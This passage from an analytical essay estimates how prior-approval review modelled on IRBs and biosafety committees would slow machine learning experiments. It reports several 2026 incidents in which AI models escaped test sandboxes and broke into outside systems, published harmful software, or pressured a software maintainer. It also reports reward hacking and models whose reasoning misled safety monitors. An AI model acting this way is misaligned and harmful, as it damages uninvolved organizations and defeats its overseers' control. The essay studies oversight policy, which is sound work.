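If *S* is 1, review adds no time, and if *S* is 2, the work takes twice as long. The table shows some cases in which every experiment needs its own approval, so *n* = 1. These cases are illustrations rather than measurements, although the delays are turnaround times from real committees. Using those times for *D* assumes that no other useful work was done during the wait.

| Illustration | *T* | *D* | *S* |
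|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year trial, IRB time at Vanderbilt | 1,095 days | 47 days | 1.04 |
| Training run at Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit, Boston full-board time | 262 days | 22 days | 1.08 |
| 60-day training run, Boston full-board time | 60 days | 22 days | 1.37 |
| Four-hour run, Boston expedited time | 4 hours | 5 days | 31 |
| Four-hour run, Boston full-board time | 4 hours | 22 days | 133 |

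The trial is slowed the least in proportion to its length, even though its committee is the slowest in the table. A four-hour run would take 31 times as long even with Boston University's expedited review, which is about as fast as IRB review gets. The arithmetic supports the argument if the argument concludes only that an equal delay would slow short experiments proportionally more.

The 60-day run is less clear-cut. Its team spends weeks preparing with smaller runs, and if it settled its plan early enough for a committee to review it during those weeks, *D* might shrink to zero and *S* to 1. Even without overlap, the wait could bring a small benefit, because hardware and algorithms together improve by about 9% in 22 days at the rates Epoch AI assumes. The team could use those improvements only if it could change the plan without another review.

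By the same formula, review could add at most 12 minutes to a four-hour run, or 5%, if *S* is to stay at 1.05. A committee can't meet in 12 minutes, but software can make some kinds of decision in that time. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks each action before its agents take it, usually within seconds. The monitor decides whether to block an action, which is a much narrower question than whether to run the experiment at all.

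The figure of 133 may be too high, because it holds only if the researcher starts each run as soon as the last one ends. Suppose she launches one run a day and spends the rest of the day analyzing results, writing code and sleeping. Without review, she gets one result every 24 hours, so adding 22 days to each cycle would make it take 23 times as long. The figure of 133 is more accurate for an agent that works around the clock.

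An estimate of review delay from biomedicine may also be too low, because the delay depends partly on how few applications a biomedical committee receives. A researcher who completes six machine learning runs a day would file twelve applications in two days, more than the nine used to calculate the Boston median. The committee would fall further behind every day unless it became much larger.

If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments had to wait 22 days for review, and the agent ran them one after another, they would take about 42 years. In practice, he would have given up or asked for one approval covering all of them.

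### Short studies that wait as long as trials

Review delay adds proportionally less to trials than to other biomedical studies, which are much shorter. In a chart review, for example, a researcher uses a hospital's existing medical records to answer a question, such as how often patients on a certain drug came back within a month. Suppose that reading the records takes her two weeks. At the VA hospital with the 103 protocols, review took a median of 82 days even for exempt studies. With that delay, her study would take 96 days, for an *S* of 6.9. At Boston University, where the median for exempt studies is seven days, *S* would be 1.5.

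Simpler studies don't always get faster decisions, either. Abu-Shaheen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis from one center in which IRB approval took 46.8 days on average. Approval took about as long for observational studies, which give no experimental treatment, as for trials of drugs and devices. Some observational studies last for years, so this isn't direct evidence about short ones, but it suggests that the wait has little to do with the length of the study. IFP's biobank study is an extreme example of this.

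The claim that biomedical review delays are short compared with the study is false for chart reviews and surveys, where the wait can be longer than the research itself. The same can be true of machine learning experiments, so chart reviews and surveys are a better guide than trials to how review would affect machine learning.

The comparison is still imperfect because a chart review is usually a single study, so the researcher waits for review only once. A machine learning researcher may need fifty runs in a row, each depending on the results of the last. At four hours each, the runs would take a little over eight days in total, but a 22-day wait before each one would extend that to about three years.

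### Patients wait in days

The slowdown factor measures how much review slows research, not how much harm the delay does. A 47-day delay adds about 4% to a three-year trial and about 1% to a ten-year trial. If the treatment works, patients wait 47 days longer for it in both cases. The ISIS-2 calculation had other faults, but the delay was correctly counted in months rather than as a share of the trial's length.

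A delay can also do harm out of proportion to its length. Mittal and colleagues report that trials that are slow to open are more likely to close early because too few patients join, and that a late result may be obsolete if doctors have since changed the standard treatment. Most of these trials enroll people with advanced cancer, who have little time to wait. A slowdown factor of 1.04 therefore doesn't show that an IRB does little harm to cancer research.

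For the same reason, the harm review would do to machine learning depends on what the delayed results were worth, so a factor of 133 does not prove that review would be a disaster. If the runs would have made a small model train slightly faster, the company that owns it loses some time and money. If they would have revealed a fault in a safety method, the delay may also harm people outside the company.

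People also disagree about whether slower progress in AI would be bad. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown among companies developing the most advanced AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed. Someone who wants a slowdown might count part of the review delay as a benefit. But a rule that made every four-hour run wait 22 days would delay safety research as much as other research. It would also be poorly suited to slowing the largest training runs, because it would delay them least in proportion to their length.

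### Working on something else while waiting

As Hunter pointed out, researchers can do other work while they wait. A result from the study of queues shows how much other work they would need. Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, applies to any system that is stable over time:

*L* = *λW*

Here *L* is the average number of items in the system, *λ* (lambda) is the average rate at which they pass through it, and *W* is the average time each one spends inside. If a shop serves ten customers an hour and each stays for half an hour, the shop has five customers in it on average.

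Suppose a researcher used to get one result every four hours and wants to keep up that rate. Each experiment now waits 22 days for approval and then runs for four hours, which is 532 hours in total. She would need 532 ÷ 4 = 133 projects in progress at once, typically with one running and 132 waiting. The slowdown factor is also 133 because it comes from the same division.

One person can't keep track of 133 lines of research, though a company with thousands of agents might. The company would still get about 2,190 results a year, but it wouldn't get the same research done, because each project would advance only 16 or 17 steps. Without review, a single project could have advanced all 2,190.

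How much the delay matters depends on how often one result changes the choice of the next experiment. In Karpathy's test, 680 of the 700 experiments led to no improvement. If the agent had tried 35 ideas at a time, kept the best one, and repeated this 20 times, it would have had to wait only 20 times, for a total of about 14 months at 22 days each. That is far less than 42 years but still far more than two days. This estimate is optimistic because failed experiments often help a researcher decide what to try next.

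OpenAI has published some evidence on how computing use changes when a new rule blocks part of the work. On August 7, 2026, it found early signs that Astra, one of its newest models, might have dangerous hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to computing environments with higher security. Over the next week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning (RL) work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. The amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. It follows that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total for this work, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

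OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers found other uses for the computers. Hunter could cite it in support of his view, but it shows only that the computers stayed in use. A team that wanted to know how Astra behaves may learn little from training a weaker model. The researchers could also switch to other work because the new restrictions applied to one class of model. If every run needed approval, they could switch only to projects that a committee had already approved.

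### Waiting for computers

Machine learning researchers often have to wait for computers anyway. If a job would spend six hours in a queue and a reviewer approves it in that time, review adds no delay. Denain and Wu list waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging among the reasons that experiments use hardware less efficiently than final training runs do. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" for progress and expects it may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. When every machine is in use, holding back one run lets another start sooner, so a company might complete nearly as many runs as it would without review.

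Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a company can speed up its research a lot despite such limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating how the company uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and said it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. If nothing else is holding the research back much, a new wait for approval is more likely to slow it down.

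Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The finding is also compatible with ordinary queues, since a researcher can wait six hours for a machine even while the company moves faster than it did a year ago.

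Reviewing an experiment while it waits in a queue for computers can save at most the length of the wait. Suppose a researcher already waits a day for computers before each four-hour run, so she gets a result every 28 hours. If each run also needed a 22-day review that began when she joined the queue, and a computer was free as soon as the run was approved, she would get a result every 532 hours, or 19 times as long as before.

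## One approval for many experiments

The slowdown factor of 133 holds only if every four-hour run needs its own approval. Biomedical committees rarely work at that level of detail. An IRB that approves a trial of a sleeping pill doesn't review each patient or each dose, and the microbiologist's biosafety committee doesn't review each flask of *Salmonella*. The burden on machine learning would therefore depend heavily on how much work one approval could cover.

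### What a biomedical approval covers

An IRB protocol covers everyone who takes part in the study. If 3,000 people enroll in the sleeping-pill trial, the board approves the procedures once and the researchers repeat them 3,000 times. One patient's result usually doesn't change what the researchers do with the next. The trial is therefore more like a machine learning sweep, in which a researcher decides on dozens of similar runs at once, than a series of experiments that build on each other.

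In a platform trial, researchers can add or drop treatments while the trial continues, whereas an ordinary trial compares a fixed set of treatments and then ends. They write a master protocol for the shared parts, such as who can join and what to measure. RECOVERY, a British trial for people in hospital with COVID-19, began in March 2020 with a few existing drugs and later added others, including the arthritis drug tocilizumab.

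Each new treatment still needs approval as an amendment to the master protocol, because a committee can't judge the risks of a drug that nobody has proposed yet. The master protocol saves time because the committee doesn't have to review the shared parts from scratch and hospitals are already enrolling patients.

The biosafety registration is the closest parallel to a line of machine learning research. Once the committee has approved the microbiologist's bacterium, her vectors, the kinds of genes she will insert and her containment, she can try a brighter protein one week and a different growth medium the next, choosing each experiment based on the last. University registrations commonly last about three years, with a check every year. The University of Alabama's *Purpose of Project Registration* lists amendments, annual renewals and inspection reports among the items its committee reviews.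 If she does two experiments a week for three years, one approval covers about 300 experiments.

### Which changes go back to the committee

An approval that covers years of work needs a process for amending it. At Drexel University in Philadelphia, a biologist must get the biosafety committee's approval before putting a change into effect. Drexel University's *Submitting Changes to a Biosafety Protocol* explains that a subcommittee first comments on the amendment, the biologist revises it, and the committee considers it at its next meeting. But the biosafety coordinator approves personnel changes as they come in.

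How long an amendment waits therefore depends on when the committee meets. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* sets no minimum number of meetings and advises committees to meet as often as the volume and risk of their work require. If a committee meets monthly, an amendment waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, even if it needs no revision.

Universities differ in which changes need full committee review. The University of Minnesota's *Amendments to IBC Applications* sends most changes to experimental procedures to the full committee and leaves changes to funding and personnel to staff. The University of Notre Dame also lets staff approve personnel changes, except a change of principal investigator, the person who runs the project. UMass Dartmouth is more permissive: a single designated reviewer can approve minor amendments that don't alter the biosafety level, the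 containment or how the hazard is managed.

Some changes are too large for an amendment. Ohio State University's *Biosafety Protocols and Amendments* requires a new protocol if the work introduces different biosafety risks, for example by adding a new type of pathogen or human cells, or if a new agent calls for different precautions. These conditions concern the work's hazards rather than the hypothesis it tests. But the university also requires a new protocol when "the scope of the project has changed", which could refer to the scientific aims.

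For research on human subjects, the Common Rule allows expedited review of "minor" changes but doesn't define the word. HHS's *SACHRP Recommendation regarding definition of a minor change in research* (2011) gives a definition approved by a federal advisory committee. At Oregon State University, a change is minor if it doesn't substantially alter the risks or the research design, or change the number of subjects by more than 10%. The sleep researcher could add five people to a study of a hundred through expedited review. Adding a chest X-ray would require full board review, because that procedure isn't eligible for expedited review.

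### Five hundred runs under one approval

Suppose one approval covers 500 four-hour runs (*n* = 500), done one after another around the clock. The runs take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. A 22-day review adds 528 hours, so the slowdown factor *S* is 1 + 528/2,000, or 1.26. To keep *S* at or below 1.05, the review could take up to 100 hours, compared with 12 minutes when every run needs its own approval. Boston University's median for expedited review is five days, or 120 hours, which is slightly over that limit.

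The number of runs matters less than the total time they take, as the following examples show. Each assumes one 22-day review and no amendments.

| Work that one approval covers | Time the work takes | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| One four-hour run | 4 hours | 133 |
| Karpathy's 700 experiments | 2 days | 12 |
| 500 four-hour runs, back to back | 83 days | 1.26 |
| 500 four-hour runs, one a day | 500 days | 1.04 |
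| Any number of runs over three years | 1,095 days | 1.02 |

Even with a single approval for all 700 experiments, Karpathy's agent would have taken 24 days instead of two. Faster agents use up an approval sooner if it covers a fixed number of runs. If the approval instead lasts until a set date, the shortness of machine learning experiments largely stops mattering. The team can also apply for renewal before that date, so only the first wait delays the work.

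Amendments can undo much of this gain. Suppose the team needs committee approval for four changes during the 500 runs, and all work stops for 22 days each time. Including the initial approval, the team then waits 110 days for 83 days of runs, and *S* rises to 2.32. If an office could settle each change in an hour, the four delays would add only 0.2% of the run time. The difference is smaller if the team can do other useful runs under the existing approval, but a line of research often depends on the change under review.

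### What the approval could cover

A company could approve a whole project, such as making small language models learn faster. This would be convenient for researchers, who already organize their work into projects. But reviewers can tell little about a project's danger from its goal. Two teams could both be trying to improve a model's programming ability, one with a small model on an isolated computer and the other with the company's best model and a network connection.

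The company could instead approve a range of settings. Software can check whether a run falls within the range before starting it, so the researcher wouldn't have to wait for another review. But most settings have little to do with danger. A reviewer who limits the learning rate still doesn't know whether the model can reach the internet. Ranges are more useful for settings that help predict how capable the model will become, such as its size and the amount of computing used to train it.

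For RL, the company could approve the training environment, which consists of the tasks, the software the model acts in and the rule for scoring the model. The same environment may be used in many runs. Anthropic already certifies environments, and doing so has taken a lot of work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before using it in another training run.

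During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Some had broken tasks or faulty configurations, and others allowed reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the assigned task. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

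These flaws can make a model dangerous as well as less useful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In later cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to hold it, and attack other systems. It had not behaved as badly in the same simulations before that training. Because the environments can affect the risk, reviewers have more reason to examine them than the learning rate.

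An approval could also cover a class of model with stated tools and access. OpenAI has rules of roughly this form, though they set conditions for runs rather than grant approval. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its rules afterwards. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tool use by a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. A researcher can tell whether this rule applies to her run without explaining what she hopes to learn from it.

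OpenAI favors approving the largest training runs individually. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. One approval per run is less of a burden at this scale, because approving a 60-day run covers two months of work. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

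For small and medium-sized runs, a class of model with stated tools and access seems the best basis for an approval, because it indicates what could go wrong and stays the same across hundreds of runs. The approval could also specify certified environments and a compute limit.

### An approval for training on coding tasks

Suppose a team wants to use RL to make a model better at fixing software bugs. An approval might let the team train any model no more capable than the company's current public one. The model could write and run code for up to ten minutes per task, in a sandbox with no network connection. The tasks would have to come from certified environments, and the model must not be able to see or edit the tests that score its work. Each run would have a stated compute limit, and the approval would expire after six months.

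This approval contains no hypothesis, learning rate or list of runs. The table shows how it might handle changes that the team could want.

| Change | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new learning rate, or a sweep over fifty of them | The team proceeds | The model's tools and access stay the same |
| A smaller model | The team proceeds | It is within the limit on capability |
| More tasks from certified environments | The team proceeds | The company has already checked them |
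| A new team member | An office confirms their training | The experiment itself doesn't change |
| A new environment of the same kind | An office confirms its certification | The approval already allows this kind of task |
| A more capable starting model | The committee reviews it | It could do more harm with the same tools |
| Access to software packages on the internet | The committee reviews it | The model would gain a network connection |
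| Tasks that involve breaking into computers | The committee reviews it | Training would teach the model to attack systems |
| Several copies of the model that can exchange messages | The committee reviews it | They could cooperate in ways that one copy can't |

If the team wants to raise the time limit from ten minutes per task to ten hours, an increase that large should go to the committee, even though the model would have the same tools and sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Whoever writes the approval therefore has to know in advance that the time limit matters.

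### Research that changes direction with every result

Critics of prior approval can object that machine learning researchers choose each step from the last result, so they can't write a plan worth reviewing. A plan to "try ways to improve programming" will last for years, but the reviewer will learn almost nothing from it. If the team instead lists its next ten runs, the reviewer has something to examine, but the third result will probably make the other seven obsolete, and the team would then need amendments every week.

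The coding approval avoids much of this problem because it limits hazards and access but leaves the scientific aims open. The reviewer doesn't need to know which idea the team will try next if none of the permitted runs could do serious damage. Similarly, the microbiologist's committee reviews her organism, inserted genes and containment without asking for a schedule of experiments.

An IRB would find this harder because it has to decide whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the knowledge the study should produce, so it needs to know the study's aims. The biosafety registration is a better starting point for an approval rule for AI experiments. But a reviewer who doesn't ask about aims can't reject a risky experiment for being pointless. This gap is serious only when the permitted risks are large.

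A limit on hazards also works only if the reviewer knows what the hazards are, and training can change them. The coding team is allowed to train only models that are no more capable than the public one, but training is meant to make a model more capable. A run can therefore start within the limit and finish outside it, even if no one changes the plan.

Biologists occasionally get this kind of surprise too. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. But unlike most laboratory work on organisms, most model training is meant to make its subject more capable.

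OpenAI had to change its rules for this reason in August, after the early signs of Astra's hacking abilities. It required more secure computing environments for Astra and extended its monitoring requirement from RL training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still paused because they had not moved to environments that met the new standard. If an outside committee had approved those workloads in July, based on what OpenAI then knew about Astra, the approvals would have been out of date by August.

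An approval could require the team to test the model at set intervals during training and return to the committee if its scores exceed a threshold. This would catch only abilities that someone has thought to measure. In July, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its existing evaluations had not captured. A rule that relied on those evaluations alone would have let the work continue.

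Environments that look acceptable separately can also cause problems in combination. In February, while training a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had carried the habit over from environments whose instructions did mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the environments. Staff watching the run caught the problem, which a reviewer approving each environment beforehand could easily have missed.

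One such discovery may affect many approvals at once. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all related training runs immediately if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. If forty teams were training versions of the same model under forty separate approvals, one finding could stop them all, and the committee could receive forty amendments in the same week. It would then have to decide whose work to review first. When OpenAI chose which paused Astra workloads to move first to its more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research.

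## Differences other than speed

The slowdown factor measures only waiting time. Two reviews that take the same number of days can differ in how much work they involve and how much harm they prevent, so biomedical figures could mislead about AI even if every experiment took equally long. Some differences make AI experiments less work to review than biomedical studies, while others make review more work or less effective. Much of the evidence comes from 2026, when several AI models broke into the computers of uninvolved organizations during tests.

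### The evaluation incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing so. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, broke into Hugging Face's live systems and took answers to the test there. They also got into four accounts on other online services. The models carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible.

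OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude broke into the live systems of three organizations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but its machine was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment. In the worst case, Claude obtained login details and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published harmful software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems.

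In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been too willing to continue when their actions could do harm. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

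A government evaluation also went wrong. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the British government, deliberately gave internet access to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model was supposed to attack a simulated network. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it instead tried, unsuccessfully, to get harmful code into a real software project and pressured the person who maintains it.

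Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it first checked, and METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But the incidents show that an evaluation can harm people outside the company, even though it doesn't train anything.

### Short runs can be dangerous

The 2026 incidents suggest that reviewing only the largest and longest runs would not be enough, even though those runs produce the most capable models and a wait delays them least in proportion to their length. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the attack on Hugging Face took a weekend. A rule that covered only runs longer than a week would have missed them all, and so would a rule that covered only training. A release review would also have missed the most capable model in the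 OpenAI incident, a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

These evaluations were dangerous partly because large training runs had produced models that could hack into a company, which is an argument for a size threshold. But a committee that approved the training run months earlier would not have known that somebody would later leave a test machine online.

The danger also depends on the model's behavior. When Anthropic recreated part of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

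Even a small model on a routine task can affect strangers. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The harm was trivial because the tip was marked as spam and went no further. But no threshold based on computing power would have caught it.

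Length still matters somewhat, because a model that works for 34 hours has more chances to do harm than one that works for ten minutes. But the break-ins shared other features that matter more: a capable model instructed to attack something, the usual safeguards switched off, and a way to reach the outside world. Similarly, a biosafety committee doesn't set the containment for the microbiologist's *Salmonella* by the length of her experiment.

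If approval has to cover evaluations as well as frontier training, there is far more to review. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, and a person who spent ten minutes on each run would need about 23,500 hours, or nearly 12 years of full-time work, to find those six.

### Checks that software can make

People wouldn't have to review every run. Software can check some of a run's code and settings, and before an evaluation starts, it could test whether the machine can reach the internet. Anthropic lists this kind of check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. One person could also have inspected Irregular's test environment once, since all four incidents happened in evaluations that Irregular had built. For checks like these, figures based on committees reading applications overstate the burden of reviewing machine learning experiments.

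The same check would probably not have stopped OpenAI's models. Their environment had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. An automatic check can confirm that a known barrier is in place, but not that it will hold.

Software also records each run, which allows experiments to be reviewed afterwards on a scale no IRB could attempt. Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. It later searched about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had written and done. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude found no further cases as serious as the four.

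This kind of search can fail, as Anthropic's first one did when it missed a whole set of transcripts, including the one from January. Anthropic also tested some new monitors on the old incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". Software can reduce the number of runs people have to read, but somebody still has to judge the difficult ones.

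### Stopping a run and starting again

A doctor can't pause a drug trial for a month and then carry on where she left off, because patients in the middle of treatment may get worse and some will drop out. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, so a team can halt a run and later resume from the last copy. Evaluations are even easier to stop. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it saw the first signs of trouble, though its wider response included moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

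Reviewers can therefore approve a run with more questions unanswered than they could a trial, which should make review quicker. But halting a run doesn't undo what the model has already done to other people. The harmful software was online for only an hour. Someone also has to notice the problem in time, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January incident.

### Participants and bystanders

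Most machine learning runs have no participants, so an IRB's questions about recruitment, consent and privacy don't apply. The ISIS-2 estimate of deaths rests on a delay blamed on consent rules, so it doesn't carry over to runs that enroll nobody. IRB turnaround times will also overstate the burden to the extent that they include time spent revising consent forms, though the published figures don't show what share that is. Biosafety review times don't include such revisions, because those reviews don't involve consent forms.

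AI experiments can still hurt people, but those people are bystanders, whom most IRB rules don't cover. A trial participant knows that she is in a trial, can leave it, and will probably tell the doctor if she feels ill. The organizations that Claude broke into hadn't consented, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed. A committee therefore can't rely on consent or complaints and has to judge the risk to bystanders itself. IRB figures include very little of that work, so biosafety figures would be a better guide.

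The review process at Stanford gives some idea of how researchers would respond to such questions. Bernstein and colleagues persuaded a university institute to withhold grants until researchers had discussed their project's risks to society with a panel of faculty from fields as different as medicine and history. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It followed up with the researchers at least once on all the large proposals and on 29% of the small ones. In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

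That is encouraging for a review that happens once per project, but the panel mostly raised issues such as harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. It had no reason to check whether a test machine was online.

### Who controls the experiment

CENTER-TBI needed approval for dozens of hospitals in 18 countries. An AI company often owns the computers, the model and the software, so a single reviewer could see the whole experiment and order changes to any part of it. In those cases, figures from multisite trials greatly overstate the burden of review.

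Machine learning experiments can involve more than one organization, as clinical trials can. In the evaluations that went wrong at Anthropic, Anthropic supplied the model and the instructions, Irregular supplied the environment, and neither knew that the environment was online. A committee reviewing the written plan would have read that Claude had no internet access and might well have approved it. In the AISI test, a government body ran a company's model under its own rules. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. These requirements add paperwork, much as agreements between hospitals do in a trial.

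### Hazards that nobody has listed

Reviewers of machine learning experiments have no list comparable to the one in the NIH guidelines, which classify microbes by the danger they pose to healthy adults. When the microbiologist applies to work with *Salmonella*, her committee can look up its classification there. Biologists also have decades of experience with laboratory infections.

The risks are hard to define, as an early attempt shows. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of language technology researchers about "dual use", defined as any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main application. Of the 48 who completed the survey, 56% agreed with the definition, but most found it too vague and wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant. The respondents worked on 180 different tasks and named harms from fraud to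 government surveillance.

The sample was small, and the survey predates the models that cause concern now. The survey's definition also covers only misuse by people, so it wouldn't include a model that attacks an outsider while trying to complete its assigned task.

More recently, Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of behavior as serious as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added such tests and plans to publish what it learns about its models' behavior more regularly. AI reviewers may therefore have a useful record of past cases in a few years, but for now they would have to work out many hazards themselves, which takes longer than looking them up.

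New behavior can also appear after a run has started. In May and June, OpenAI began RL runs for several research models, including the one that later drove the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the training environments weren't supposed to let agents communicate, but a message board emerged anyway. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic warned investors its indicators may lag, so it might recognize a major acceleration in development only after it had happened. Unlike a model in training, a drug doesn't change during its trial, though it can have unexpected side effects. Biomedical figures for initial review therefore leave out the further checks that a training run would need.

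### Secrets and scarce reviewers

AI companies protect many of their methods only by keeping them secret, and they worry that outside evaluators could take what they learn to rivals. IRBs also deal with trade secrets, since drug companies send them confidential protocols, but a drug company often has a patent before it tests a drug on patients.

These worries make outside review laborious. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators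 had no right to disclose the removed information independently.

Reviewers who hold secrets also have to protect them. Attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models in March and probed METR's systems in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it has since spent more on security.

Few people outside the companies are qualified to do this work. METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents over an initial eight weeks, so two of the leading developers were relying on the same small organization within months of each other. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic's arrangement with METR has also raised questions about independent oversight. If companies use their own staff instead, outsiders have to take their word for the result, and Chan thinks "we can't trust them completely".

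Most IRB members work for the institution whose research they review, as an AI company's internal reviewers would. But an IRB can draw on a whole university and usually has members with no stake in the study. A company that wanted five experts to review a hacking evaluation might have to take them from the team that designed it. Biomedical fees and hours would then understate the burden of review.

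### Rivals that don't wait

US clinical trials of drugs need IRB approval whichever company runs them, so a company knows that its American competitors have to wait too. An AI company that adopts prior approval on its own doesn't know whether its competitors will wait. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic told investors in a filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets the same filing as showing that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

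A company has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence about how far a delay would set it back. Anthropic had just delayed a new model for over a month to guard against theft. Still, a delay hurts a company more if its rivals keep working, and biomedical figures don't include that harm. The problem would largely disappear if a law covered every competing developer, but a national law would leave out developers abroad.

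### The differences side by side

In the table, "overstate" means that review would burden AI research less than biomedical figures suggest, and "understate" means that it would do so more.

| Difference | Biomedical figures | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software can check settings and search logs | Overstate | Moderate: searches found real incidents, but the first one missed a case |
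| A team can halt and restart a run | Overstate | Strong that halting is easy; it doesn't undo harm to outsiders |
| Most runs have no participants or consent forms | Overstate, for IRB figures | Strong on direction; nobody has measured the size |
| One organization often controls everything | Overstate, where true | Mixed: an outside partner built all four tests that went wrong at Anthropic |
| Bystanders bear the risk | Understate, especially IRB figures | Strong: the organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins |
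| Reviewers have no settled list of hazards | Understate | Moderate: one small, old survey and several recent surprises |
| New behavior can appear during training | Understate | Moderate: documented cases, but no estimate of how often |
| Companies keep their methods secret | Understate | Moderate: mainly one pilot with two evaluators |
| Qualified reviewers are few and often depend on the developer | Understate | Moderate on independence; indirect on scarcity |
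| Rivals may not wait | Understate, unless a rule binds them all | Weak: mostly a company's warning to investors |
| Short evaluations can cause outside harm, so review can't cover only long runs | Understate | Strong that it happens; weak on how often |

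## Sorting experiments by risk, and starting on notice

An AI company that reviewed only its longest runs would miss short evaluations that can harm outsiders, but having people review every run would take a very large staff. Biologists have a similar problem, because most work with recombinant DNA is harmless but some isn't. NIH handles this by sorting experiments by risk before review, so many can start without waiting.

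### When a biologist can start

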